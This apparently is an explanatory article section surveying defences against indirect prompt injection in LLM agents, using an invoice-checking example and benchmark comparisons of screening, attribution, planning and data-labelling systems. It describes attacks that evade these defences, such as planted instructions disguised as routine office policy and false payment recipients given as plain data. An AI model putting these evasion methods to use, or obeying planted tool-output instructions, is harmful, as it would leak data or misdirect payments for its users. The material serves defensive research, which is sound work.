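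A classifier, usually a small model trained on examples of injections, scores each output and blocks the suspicious ones. In the same tests, a classifier called PIGuard cut attack success to 0.9%, but the agent then completed only 35% of ordinary tasks, down from 58%. PromptArmor has a general-purpose LLM find planted instructions and delete them, so the agent can still use the rest of the output. With PromptArmor, attack success was 0.5% and the agent completed 54% of ordinary tasks.

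Both methods depend on recognising a command. In an example from He and colleagues, planted text that got past PromptArmor described sending a company's messages to an outside site as a routine step after a new colleague joins. It read like office policy and contained no instruction to ignore anything.

Parsing keeps only the data that the agent needs and discards everything else, without trying to recognise attacks. In the system from Yu and colleagues, an LLM first writes a description of the data expected from a call, including their format and limits. After the tool runs, the LLM extracts the data that fit this description, and only those data reach the agent. From the invoice, the agent would get S-1042 and 1,860 but not the request to email the ledger.

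This doesn't work when the agent needs a long passage, for instance to summarise an email. For these cases, Yu and colleagues add a check that tests whether the passage triggers a tool call when the model reads it. If it does, the model deletes the words responsible. The check would probably also flag a set-up guide that the user wants the agent to follow.

Against AgentDojo's strongest standard attack, parsing and the extra check together cut the attack success rate from 26.5% to 0.5% with gpt-oss-120b and from 29.8% to 0.1% with Qwen3 32B. They also reduced completion of ordinary tasks, from 62% to 48% with gpt-oss-120b and from 84% to 45% with Qwen3 32B, because the LLM could drop something the task needed on each extra pass. Parsing alone reduced completion less, to 55% and 64% respectively, but let more attacks through.

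### In the model

Developers can also train the model to give instructions in tool outputs less weight than the user's instructions. StruQ trains it with special separators between instructions and data. SecAlign trains it on pairs of responses, teaching it to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows the injected instruction.

He et al. tested StruQ and SecAlign on Llama 3 8B. Each cut attack success to zero, but ordinary task completion fell from 35% to 18% with StruQ and to 24% with SecAlign. With Meta-SecAlign, a later version for a larger model, 0.8% of attacks succeeded and task completion rose from 60% to 78%. He et al. attribute most of that gain to the training fixing badly formatted tool calls, so it is weak evidence of how the security training itself affects task completion.

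Developers of commercial models publish prompt injection results for the finished model, which reflect all of its training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety report released with a model. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) cites a coding result from the Claude Fable 5 system card, from a test that let attackers adapt their text over 200 attempts per scenario.

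TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool responses.

| Model | What the test measures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks on a browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
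| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests, share of attempts that succeed | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests, share of attempts that succeed | 2.94% |

These figures can't rank the companies, because a share of attempts is a different measure from success after 15 attempts. The two measures can differ widely. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would pass 90% within 15 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

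Results also vary within one company's tests. The security company NeuralTrust notes that the GPT-5.6 models resisted known attacks through connectors almost perfectly, but scored only 0.897 to 0.946 against attacks through search and function calling, which agents in a tool chain depend on.

Outside tests have been less favourable. In the test of eight models described earlier, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed planted text in about two thirds of the coding and office runs where it read that text. Wang and colleagues found that MetaPI's revised attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time on AppWorld, even against GPT-5.6 Luna.

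Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since these tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes automatic monitoring of one of these models whenever it uses tools in external deployment. The monitoring looks for misaligned behaviour in general, but it shows that OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone.

### Before a call runs

A check on proposed calls can examine what the agent is about to do without analyzing the wording of the invoice. The simplest version compares each call with a list of rules. In *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an LLM derives the rules from the user's request before any tool runs, and the user confirms them. The rules cover tools, commands, file paths and network destinations, and the system asks the user about any call the rules don't settle. For the invoice check, the rules might allow access to the invoice folder and the ledger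 but no outgoing email.

ClawGuard blocked every attack in AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks. But the five models in the study already resisted at least 92.78% of those attacks without it, so the tests left little room for improvement. ClawGuard did not stop every attack that used hostile tool descriptions, but it raised average resistance to them from 62.1% to 89.5% on one benchmark.

Causal attribution builds on the counterfactual test of whether the agent would still make a call if a tool output were different. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request masked. If the agent proposes the same call, the tool outputs probably prompted it rather than the user.

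AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues, keeps the user's request and weakens the outputs. Let $p_t(c)$ be the probability that the agent proposes call $c$ at step $t$, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ the probability when the outputs still supply facts but no longer steer the agent. The control effect of the outputs on the call is

$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Suppose the planted request raises the probability of the email from 1% to 90%. The control effect is then $\log 90$, or about 4.5. If the probability of the ledger query changes only from 90% to 95%, its control effect is about 0.05. Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard tests whether the call reappears in a second run:

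1. The agent proposes a call from its normal context.
2. Another LLM rewrites the tool outputs. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so that an instruction to send the ledger becomes a statement that the text asks for the ledger. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons given for an action.
3. The agent's model runs again on the rewritten outputs, with the earlier calls unchanged.
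4. Software compares the two proposals. The call passes if the same function appears with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, an LLM judges whether the call still fits the user's task.
5. The harness runs a call that passes. For any other call, it returns an empty result with a warning.

The query for S-1042 should reappear because the user's question requires it and the rewritten invoice still contains the number. The question doesn't require an email, so that call should disappear. The agent works from the original outputs throughout because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues made it work from the rewritten outputs, it completed 62% of ordinary tasks, down from 71%.

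AttriGuard stopped all four standard attacks on AgentDojo in every trial of the main comparison. Compared with no defence, ordinary task completion rose to 67% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 60% to 54% with Llama 3.3 70B. The agent took about three times as long. The tests excluded cases where the user let untrusted content decide the action and cases where the attacker only wanted to change the agent's text.

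Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) got weaker results for AttriGuard when they reran it with three other models in *AgentSentry*. Average attack success was between 1.5% and 7.3%, and AttriGuard intervened wrongly in 21% to 26% of ordinary tasks. The team was comparing AttriGuard with its own defence, and the models differed, but the errors on ordinary tasks would be a serious problem for a company that uses the agent every day.

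AgentSentry tests the agent each time a tool output arrives. It saves the agent's state and runs the model under up to four conditions, without executing any of the calls the model proposes.

| | Original output | Output with suspicious text removed |
|---|---|---|
| **User's request** | What is the agent about to do? | Does it still propose that call? |
| **A question about whether the output tries to direct the agent** | Which text is a command, and what call would it lead to? | Does that call disappear? |

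AgentSentry's main test raises an alarm if removing the suspicious text eliminates both the agent's proposed call and the call that the suspected command would lead to. AgentSentry also looks for a gradual shift over three steps, and for a proposed call that matches a command it found earlier. After an alarm, it removes the suspicious text and lets the agent continue.

In one test, a user asked the agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained a planted instruction to read and forward the user's email. The agent first looked up a contact and created the event. AgentSentry had already detected the planted instruction but allowed both calls, because the agent still proposed them when the instruction was removed. The agent then tried to read the email. It did not propose that call without the planted instruction, so AgentSentry withheld it.

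With AgentSentry, none of AgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded against any of the three models tested. It intervened wrongly in 2% to 5% of ordinary tasks. On the office tasks, the agent completed 92% of users' requests under attack when it was allowed to continue after an alarm, compared with 55% when the system stopped there. Runs with AgentSentry took about twice as long as undefended runs.

Longer chains were harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacks that worked through delays, stored memories or several separate sources. Of these, 11 succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard. Some of these attacks led the agent to collect too much information before sending an email the user had requested. The final call then had the right tool and recipient, and only the earlier reads showed that something was wrong.

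### MetaPI's comparison

MetaPI compared defences using its 183 attacks, which cover 107 tasks from AppWorld, VitaBench (customer-service conversations) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). The attacking model could again revise its text. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, except for Meta-SecAlign. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by utility on the same tasks without an attack.

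| Defence | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0%, 82.5% | 45.9%, 96.0% | 44.4%, 82.2% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8%, 73.6% | 24.7%, 88.8% | 22.2%, 68.9% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0%, 80.4% | 20.0%, 92.6% | 37.8%, 77.8% |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 41.7%, 77.1% | 43.5%, 92.5% | 28.9%, 73.3% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4%, 78.0% | 43.5%, 90.5% | 35.6%, 82.2% |
| MELON | 35.4%, 65.1% | 25.9%, 88.5% | 26.7%, 66.7% |
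| Meta-SecAlign | 2.1%, 22.9% | 11.8%, 13.6% | Not available |

Spotlighting had the best tradeoff on AppWorld, where it halved attack success and lowered utility by about two points, but it did much less on Terminal-Bench. Sandwiching stopped slightly more attacks on AppWorld but lowered utility by nine points. AppWorld had only 51 attacks, so the two defenses' attack success rates there differ by about two attacks. Meta-SecAlign's low attack success rates aren't comparable with the others because it ran on a Llama model that completed few tasks, and an agent that gets little done gives an attacker few openings.

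Wang and colleagues conclude that no defence they tested combined strong security with strong utility. The defences they tested included CaMeL and DRIFT, which constrain the agent's plan. They did not test parsing, AttriGuard or AgentSentry, so those methods still lack a comparable result.

### Why AgentDojo results looked better

PromptArmor and MELON achieved close to perfect scores on AgentDojo. However, AgentDojo has only 97 ordinary tasks, and each of its standard attacks inserts the same template into every case. Developers can tune a defence to those templates, and He and colleagues suspect that the templates were already in recent models' training data.

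An attacking model received a description of each defence and up to 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases, which tested how much the fixed wording mattered.

| Defence | Agent's model | Success with fixed text | Success with revised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.6% |
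| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 9.8% |

The tasks stayed the same, so a near-zero score against fixed text is weak evidence of how a defense will do against an attacker who can keep trying. AttriGuard held up best, though its developers ran this test and used its stricter setting. All the attacks that beat it were meant to make the agent visit a certain website. Visiting a site can look like a reasonable way to gather information, so the attacker needed only a mild hint, and the call survived the second run.

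MetaPI's attacks also have different goals. AgentDojo mostly tests whether an agent makes calls the user never asked for, while more than half of MetaPI's attacks redirect an action the task requires. MetaPI's environments are also more complex. The study doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of revising the text, and the models differ too, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributes to the gap.

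### When one defence breaks another

Every defence lets some attacks through, so developers often combine several. But in a tool chain, one defence's change to an output can cause errors in a later call or in the next defence. In *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences alone and in combination, over more than 26,000 runs, and traced how tasks failed.

In one task, the agent had to add text to a file whose identifier was 3. Spotlighting attached its marker to the identifier, the agent copied the altered version into its next call, and the tool reported that no such file existed. The same could happen to S-1042 when the agent copies it from the invoice into the ledger query. Exempting file identifiers from marking fixed the problem, but only if the exemption applied before the marker was added, because afterwards the cleaning defence could no longer recognise the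 text as an identifier.

The order of the defences mattered in another task, where the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The cleaning defence skipped text shorter than eight characters, so it would normally have left the title alone. But spotlighting ran first and made the title longer, and the cleaner then removed "Help" as if it were a command. The agent wrote only "me" in the second file. Running the cleaner before spotlighting fixed this.

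A check on proposed calls also needs the evidence behind them. In one case, a user asked the agent to post a message in the channel with the most members, and the agent read the membership lists and chose correctly. The harness didn't pass those lists to the checker, so the checker blocked the message, even when it was the only defence running. Supplying the lists fixed the problem. In other cases, an earlier defence had deleted values that the task needed, and telling the checker where those values had come from didn't help.

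These failures can make a combination look safer than it is. No standard attacks succeeded against an agent defended by spotlighting, PromptArmor, a call checker and a second cleaner, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, compared with 32 for an undefended agent. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences. Preserving the source information that cleaning had removed raised completion from 5% to 35%, which was still less than half the undefended agent's rate.

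With a lighter pair of defences, which put delimiters around outputs and limited the available tools, the agent completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks and 0.4% of standard attacks succeeded. When the researchers designed attacks for each complete stack, 8% succeeded against the pair and 8% against the four-defence stack. The two extra defences therefore gave no better protection in that test, and the agent completed far fewer tasks with them.

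Repairs can carry over to other combinations of defences. Chen and colleagues turned what they had learned into rules for a coding agent, which used them to repair six stacks containing defences the rules didn't cover. Ordinary task completion reached 100%, compared with 85.4% without the rules, and no attack in that test succeeded.

### A false value with no instruction

If the invoice contains the wrong supplier number, S-1024, but no planted request, the defences in this section have almost nothing to detect.

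| Defence | Why S-1024 gets through | What else it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | The agent needs a number from the invoice, trusted or not | Commands that the model follows despite the marks |
| Classifiers and cleaning | The number isn't a command | Commands worded as routine procedure |
| Parsing | The number has the right format | Commands inside long text that the task needs |
| Trained ranking | There is no instruction to rank | Instructions that seem to belong to the task |
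| Rules on calls | The ledger query is allowed | Harmful use of an allowed tool |
| Causal attribution | The rewritten or cleaned invoice still says S-1024, so the agent proposes the same query | Harmful steps that look useful, and false answers that involve no tool call |

Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their example, a user asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor, and a record gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The agent calls the right tool and the address has a valid format, so their defence lets the call through. AgentSentry has the same weakness. It was tested against 19 attacks that were designed around its methods and worked on an undefended agent. Two succeeded, and both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry removes only text it identifies as a command, so the false recipient stayed in the cleaned version.

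Attackers can find this gap through automated search. When Chen and colleagues had a model search for text that would get past complete defense stacks, it often settled on text that looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details or updated contact links.

Branch influence gets through in the same way. A false due date that lets Harlow Paper's invoice skip review has a valid format and contains no command, and the user authorised the payment call. To catch the error, the agent would need the agreed payment terms from a source that Harlow Paper can't edit.

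## Fixing the plan in advance and tracking where data came from

Screening and call checks try to limit what the model does after it reads an invoice. A developer can instead have the model choose its calls before it reads any invoice, so that an instruction planted in one can't add a call. A planned call can still use a false supplier number from the invoice, so several systems also label each value with how far to trust it and who may see it, and check the labels before any call that could do harm.

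### Writing the plan first

The agent can plan the Harlow Paper check from the user's question and the tool descriptions alone. It will need the latest invoice and then the ledger entry for the supplier number on that invoice, and the number is the only detail it doesn't yet have.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IPIGUARD*, have the model write such a plan as a dependency graph of tool calls before any tool runs. The model marks any argument it can't know yet as unknown. For the invoice task, the plan might look like this:

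```json
[
  {"id": 1, "call": "get_invoice", "needs": [],
   "args": {"supplier": "Harlow Paper", "which": "latest"}},
  {"id": 2, "call": "query_ledger", "needs": [1],
   "args": {"supplier_id": "UNKNOWN (string)"}}
]
```

The harness runs the calls in order. Before the ledger query, the model reads the invoice and fills the blank with S-1042. If the invoice also contains an instruction to email a stranger, the model may propose doing so, but the plan contains no email call and the harness won't add one.

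A completely fixed plan fails when an output shows that the agent needs more information. IPIGuard therefore lets the agent add read-only calls. In tests with GPT-4o mini, this raised completion of ordinary tasks from 53% to 65%. An and colleagues consider these extra reads safe even when planted text triggers them, and say that visiting an attacker's website has no real-world impact. But opening a web address can leak data, so such reads are not always safe.

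The plan also gives little protection when the attacker wants a call the plan already contains. If the user asked for a payment, planted text only has to change the account number that fills the blank. IPIGuard tells the model to write any instruction it finds as a separate new call. The harness doesn't run that call but returns a fake success message, so the model can treat the instruction as finished and fill the blank for the user's task. Adding this step cut attack success from 4.8% to 0.6%. The step depends on the model noticing an instruction, so it doesn't protect against a false account number in an invoice's ordinary payment details.

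Across four standard attacks on AgentDojo, IPIGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 13.2% to 0.7%. The agent completed 67% of ordinary tasks, compared with 68% without the defence, and used roughly twice as many tokens. An and colleagues used fixed attack texts. Rewording a text can't add a forbidden call to the plan, but it might produce a more convincing false argument, and these tests hardly measure that risk.

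### One model plans and another reads

In IPIGuard, the model that fills the blanks reads untrusted text. The two-model design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, keeps that text away from the planner. The planner writes the plan from the user's request. A quarantined model reads the tool outputs and returns values in a stated format, but it can't call tools or change the plan.

CaMeL, a 2025 system, is the best-known example. According to Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, its planner turns the user's request into a program, and the quarantined model interprets tool outputs while the program runs. For the invoice check, such a program might be:

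```python
invoice = get_invoice(supplier="Harlow Paper", which="latest")
fields = ask_reader("Find the supplier number and the total", invoice,
                    schema={"supplier_id": str, "total": int})
entry = query_ledger(supplier_id=fields["supplier_id"])
show_user(fields["total"] - entry["amount"])
```

The result goes to the user and never returns to the planner. A planted line can make the quarantined model report the wrong total or supplier number, but it can't add an email step to the program.

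CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against rules written for each tool. Girrens and Wang note that such rules can be very precise, but that the protection depends on every tool's rules being correct and complete.

In Microsoft's FIDES, the planner chooses one call at a time. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that FIDES stores untrusted outputs in variables, which the planner can pass to tools without seeing their contents. The planner can open a variable when it needs the contents, but FIDES then treats the planner's whole context as untrusted and restricts its later calls.

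SPA, the system from Girrens and Wang, is stricter. Its planner runs once per request, and if a check rejects the plan, the request fails. The planner gets no error message and can't try again, because repeated attempts would let it keep changing an unsafe plan until it passed.

SPA can also hide the tool descriptions from the planner, in case one is malicious. A separate step describes the tools that the user's request seems to need, the planner writes its plan using those descriptions, and a later step matches them to the real tools. That matching failed in about three quarters of trials, and the agent completed only 14% of ordinary tasks.

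### Labels and how they combine

A confidentiality label records who may see a value, and an integrity label records how far to trust it. When a program combines values, the result is as confidential as its most confidential input and as trustworthy as its least trusted one. Girrens and Wang write the rule for two values with confidentiality $c$ and integrity $i$ as

$$(c_1, i_1) \sqcup (c_2, i_2) = (c_1 \sqcup c_2,\; i_1 \sqcap i_2)$$

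Kolluri and colleagues use a list of permitted readers as the confidentiality label. Combining two lists keeps only the people on both. For integrity, $\sqcap$ takes the lower of the two trust levels.

Suppose a clerk on the accounts staff asks the question. Harlow Paper already knows what is in its invoice, but only the accounts staff may see the ledger.

| Value | Who may see it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
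| The clerk's question | Anyone | Trusted |
| The invoice, with S-1042 and 1,860 | Accounts staff and Harlow Paper | Untrusted |
| The ledger entry, 1,680 | Accounts staff | Untrusted |
| The difference, 180 | Accounts staff | Untrusted |

In SPA, a tool's output takes on the labels of the tool's inputs as well as the tool's own. The ledger entry is therefore untrusted, even though the company keeps its ledger carefully. The entry's amount may be right, but the untrusted invoice determined which entry the tool fetched.

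Before any tool runs, SPA checks that each step may receive the values the plan gives it. A tool $f$ may receive a value $x$ only if

$$C(x) \sqsubseteq C_{\text{in}}(f) \quad \text{and} \quad I_{\text{in}}(f) \sqsubseteq I(x)$$

A value passed to a tool must be no more confidential than the tool is allowed to receive, and at least as trustworthy as the tool requires. A lookup can accept untrusted values because it changes nothing. The screen that shows the answer can accept them too, but a payment tool would normally require trusted values.

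| Step in the plan | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show the difference to the clerk | Allowed | The clerk is on the accounts staff, and the screen accepts untrusted values |
| Email the difference to Harlow Paper | Blocked | Harlow Paper may not see ledger data |
| Pay the invoice if the difference is zero | Blocked | The decision to pay depends on an untrusted value |

In the last row, SPA would block the payment even if the clerk had typed the account number and amount. Any step inside a condition inherits the labels of the values the condition tests, so SPA blocks a payment that depends on the invoice's due date. This catches branch influence, but it also blocks a sensible routine that pays invoices once they match the ledger.

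Systems differ on whether to allow the email. Kolluri and colleagues let data leave if every recipient may read it or if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. If the clerk had asked the agent to email the difference to Harlow Paper, their rule would allow it because nothing on the invoice led to that request, but SPA's rule would still block it.

The labels don't reveal whether 180 is correct. They record only that someone outside the company could have affected it.

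### Why a summary stays untrusted

SPA doesn't treat the quarantined model's summary of the invoice as clean, because a planted line could affect the summary just as it could affect a sub-agent's conclusion. Girrens and Wang therefore give the model's output the combined labels of everything it read, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. A number extracted from the invoice is untrusted too, because Harlow Paper chose it.

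Labels also have to persist when data is stored. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and keep its details, then asks on Tuesday to pay it. SPA stores the details, their label and a short description separately. Tuesday's planner receives only the description, which Monday's planner wrote without reading the invoice. When the plan retrieves the details, it also retrieves the label marking them as untrusted, so the check rejects the payment.

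Hiding stored values did little to stop the planner from reusing them. With label checks on, when a request needed something that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved it in 90% of cases.

Label checks become harder when an agent can run shell commands, because a command's text may not reveal which files it will read. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a restricted environment and records the files and websites it reads. It holds back the command's file changes until a check passes, and stores a label with each saved file. If the invoice agent used such a command to write S-1042 to a supplier file, a command that read the file a month later would still inherit the untrusted label.

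### False values in a planned call

An agent can follow a fixed plan exactly and still send money to the wrong account. If the system labels data with its source, it can prevent this by blocking payments to account numbers that came from invoices, but that also blocks payment of legitimate invoices.

A better plan takes the value from somewhere the attacker can't edit. If the clerk names Harlow Paper, the agent can use that name to look up both the account and the supplier number in the company's supplier file. The name came from the clerk and the file belongs to the company, so both values are trusted. If the agent searched the file using the supplier number on the invoice instead, the result would inherit the invoice's untrusted label.

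The amount still has to come from the invoice. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could set a separate requirement for each argument. A payment tool could then require a trusted account but accept an untrusted amount, perhaps up to a limit.

Another option is to ask the user. If neither the user nor an approved source has supplied a critical value, COBRA, the system from Zingrillo and colleagues, asks for it before fixing the plan. They tested two replies on 11 tasks, with both honest and poisoned records. With honest records, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks when the user supplied the value and none when the user told it to use the record on file. No attack succeeded with either reply, but "use the address on file" is a natural answer, and it would leave the task unfinished.

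### Steering a plan between its branches

Planning ahead is particularly difficult for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since the planner can't know what will appear. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for these agents by having the planner write a plan with many branches. They tried to stop attacks like the advertisement disguised as a cookie notice by comparing the screen with the page's code and by asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but their attacks got past both defenses.

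COBRA attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees any untrusted content. The limits may cover which sites the branch can contact, which operations it can request and what values it can send. Software checks the outgoing web requests instead of the clicks, because the same click might open a preview or submit a payment.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark called STEER-Bench to test this. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful action in 90.5% of the 74 attacks that all three systems could run, and the adapted CaMeL did so in 87.8%. COBRA blocked all 74, along with 125 further attacks, but wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs. Foerster and colleagues had left CaMeL's rules on data out of the adapted version, so its figure doesn't show how CaMeL itself would perform. COBRA's developers also designed the benchmark around COBRA's protections.

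The limits depend on how accurately the planner interprets the request. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote out the correct limits for 30 cases by hand, and the planner's limits matched theirs in 28. Of the two that didn't match, one blocked a legitimate operation and one allowed an unauthorised one. COBRA also needs an approved description of a website to tell the site's operations apart. In a test with GitLab and Reddit, 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded without such descriptions, and none succeeded with them.

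For the invoice rule that pays overdue bills and queues the rest for review, COBRA could fix the payee and a maximum amount in the payment branch. A false due date might still lead the agent to pay without a review, because these limits don't verify the date, but the attacker couldn't redirect the money or exceed the maximum.

### When everything becomes untrusted

An LLM mixes everything in its context, so a system usually has to give the LLM's output the labels of all its inputs. Before long every value carries every label, and the labels no longer help tell values apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. For example, an agent that read one supplier's email in the morning would be unable to make payments for the rest of the day.

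Hiding outputs in variables delays this, because the planner keeps a trusted context until it opens one. But FIDES doesn't give its planner the rules it enforces, so the planner may open a variable needlessly and lose permission for a call it needs later. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the planner the label on its context and the rules for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

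Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a variable, which means marking its contents as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten jobs for the agent, each of which needs a trusted context. One endorsement lets the agent do all ten, while opening the email unendorsed would require ten separate approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole email. If the ninth job came from an attacker and the user only skimmed the list, the agent would carry it out without asking again, and the user would lose the extra chance to notice it that approving each call provides.

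Kolluri and colleagues measure how much an agent can do with limited help from a person:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ interventions}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without interventions than FIDES did. It also reduced total interventions on completed tasks by a factor of up to 1.9. The researchers counted interventions in attack-free runs and assumed the user would approve every request.

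Fewer requests could also make people review each one more carefully. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the prompts add up. In their tests on office-style tasks, FlowSh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox, and task completion fell by 7.9 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and completion fell by 9.7 points.

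More precise labels would reduce the problem at its source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes estimating how much each input affected an output, for instance with a counterfactual test, but lists this as open research. An estimate could also be wrong, which would weaken the firm guarantee that is the main reason to use labels.

### Tasks that need a plan nobody can write yet

If the clerk asks the agent to do whatever Harlow Paper's latest email requests, the email contains the plan. An and colleagues think users shouldn't give such instructions, because they invite attacks. IPIGuard does not add the calls that change anything, so it fails these tasks. FIDES and Prudentia can open the email, but a person must then approve the email or the actions.

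Other tasks are predictable in outline but can vary in too many ways. The planner has to write a branch in advance for each possibility, such as a credit note in place of the invoice.

Foerster and colleagues' plans for computer tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. About half of each computer-task plan went unused in any given run. Even so, this approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. Many tasks that seem to need constant observation can therefore be planned in advance, at least by a strong model.

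Zingrillo and colleagues compared COBRA with an ordinary agent on 361 such tasks, with up to five attempts at each. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the only model, the ordinary agent completed 51% and COBRA 39%. They also tried merging five plans into one with more branches. Of 55 tasks that COBRA had completed only on a later attempt, the merged plan completed 27 on the first attempt.

Choosing one step at a time makes long plans unnecessary, but it uses more tokens. Foerster and colleagues report a token overhead of 1.9 times for their version of CaMeL and 29.6 times for their version of FIDES, which sends the planner the full history at every step.

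### How many tasks the agent still completes

Wang and colleagues included CaMeL and DRIFT, another defence that constrains the agent's plan, in MetaPI's test on AppWorld. The table shows their results alongside those for SPA on AgentDojo. The two tests used different tasks and models, so only rows from the same test can be compared.

| Test | Defence | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
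| MetaPI on AppWorld | None | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| MetaPI on AppWorld | DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| MetaPI on AppWorld | CaMeL | 0% | 33.7% |
| AgentDojo | SPA, fixed plan only | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| AgentDojo | SPA, fixed plan and labels | 0% | 29.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed well under half as many tasks as it did without a defence. Wang and colleagues qualify this result by noting that an attack can succeed only if the planted text reaches the agent, so a system that often fails early will avoid attacks it never encounters. DRIFT kept most of the agent's utility but let through nearly half as many attacks as succeeded with no defence.

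The SPA rows separate the effect of the plan from that of the labels. The fixed plan alone let through 4 of 949 attacks. Adding labels stopped those four but cut utility by 24 percentage points, mostly because the checks rejected plans that passed an untrusted output to a tool requiring a trusted value. Labels added little protection in this test because its attack is mainly designed to make the agent perform the attacker's own task, which a fixed plan already prevents. Labels are most useful against false values in planned calls, and the test includes few of those.

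Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are also unfair to label systems. An agent with labels fails any task it isn't allowed to finish without approval, while the undefended agent gets credit for risky actions that a real product would ask the user to approve. In their terms, researchers have been comparing TCR@0 with a score that allows unlimited interventions. If the clerk asks the agent to pay Harlow Paper and has to confirm the payment once, the task counts as a failure under TCR@0 but a success under TCR@1. The objection is fair when a person is available to approve actions, but it doesn't help a company that wants invoices paid overnight, when no one is there to approve them.

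### Tracing an incident afterwards

A company that finds its labels too restrictive can let the agent act and examine the log later. It can't undo a payment this way, but it can find out which document caused the payment and what else the agent did.

NeuroTaint, a program from Cai and colleagues, searches the log for words or meanings shared by an untrusted source and a harmful call. If it finds none, it applies the counterfactual test. On TaintBench, a set of 400 cases built by the same team, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real flows found.

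FIDES did badly partly because it was built to check calls before they run. It treats any path from an untrusted source to a harmful call as a flow, which is a sensible precaution at that stage but produces many false alarms in an audit. It flagged 106 of the 200 harmless cases, while NeuroTaint flagged 16. On two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of flows, the two scored almost the same.

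NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows, mostly where the agent had paraphrased the text several times or stored it and retrieved it later. The share of flows NeuroTaint found fell from 94% to 55% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini, partly because the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached the harmful call, so there was no flow to find.

An investigator usually starts with one suspicious action and wants to know where it began. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, work backwards from such an action. If the agent had emailed the ledger to a stranger, their system would:

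1. find the email in the log, along with the user request that preceded it;
2. use the agent's written reasoning to link each call to the document or result that prompted it;
3. mark the calls whose action, target or limits don't fit the user's request;
4. follow the marked calls back to the outside document where they started, here the invoice.

In 94% of 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with 9,000 ordinary tool calls, AgentTracer found the exact line where the planted text entered. In a smaller comparison on 100 attacks, it found the line in 94%, the next best method in 76%, and NeuroTaint in 40%. NeuroTaint had detected 98% of the same attacks, so a tool that detects most attacks can still often fail to find where the planted text entered.

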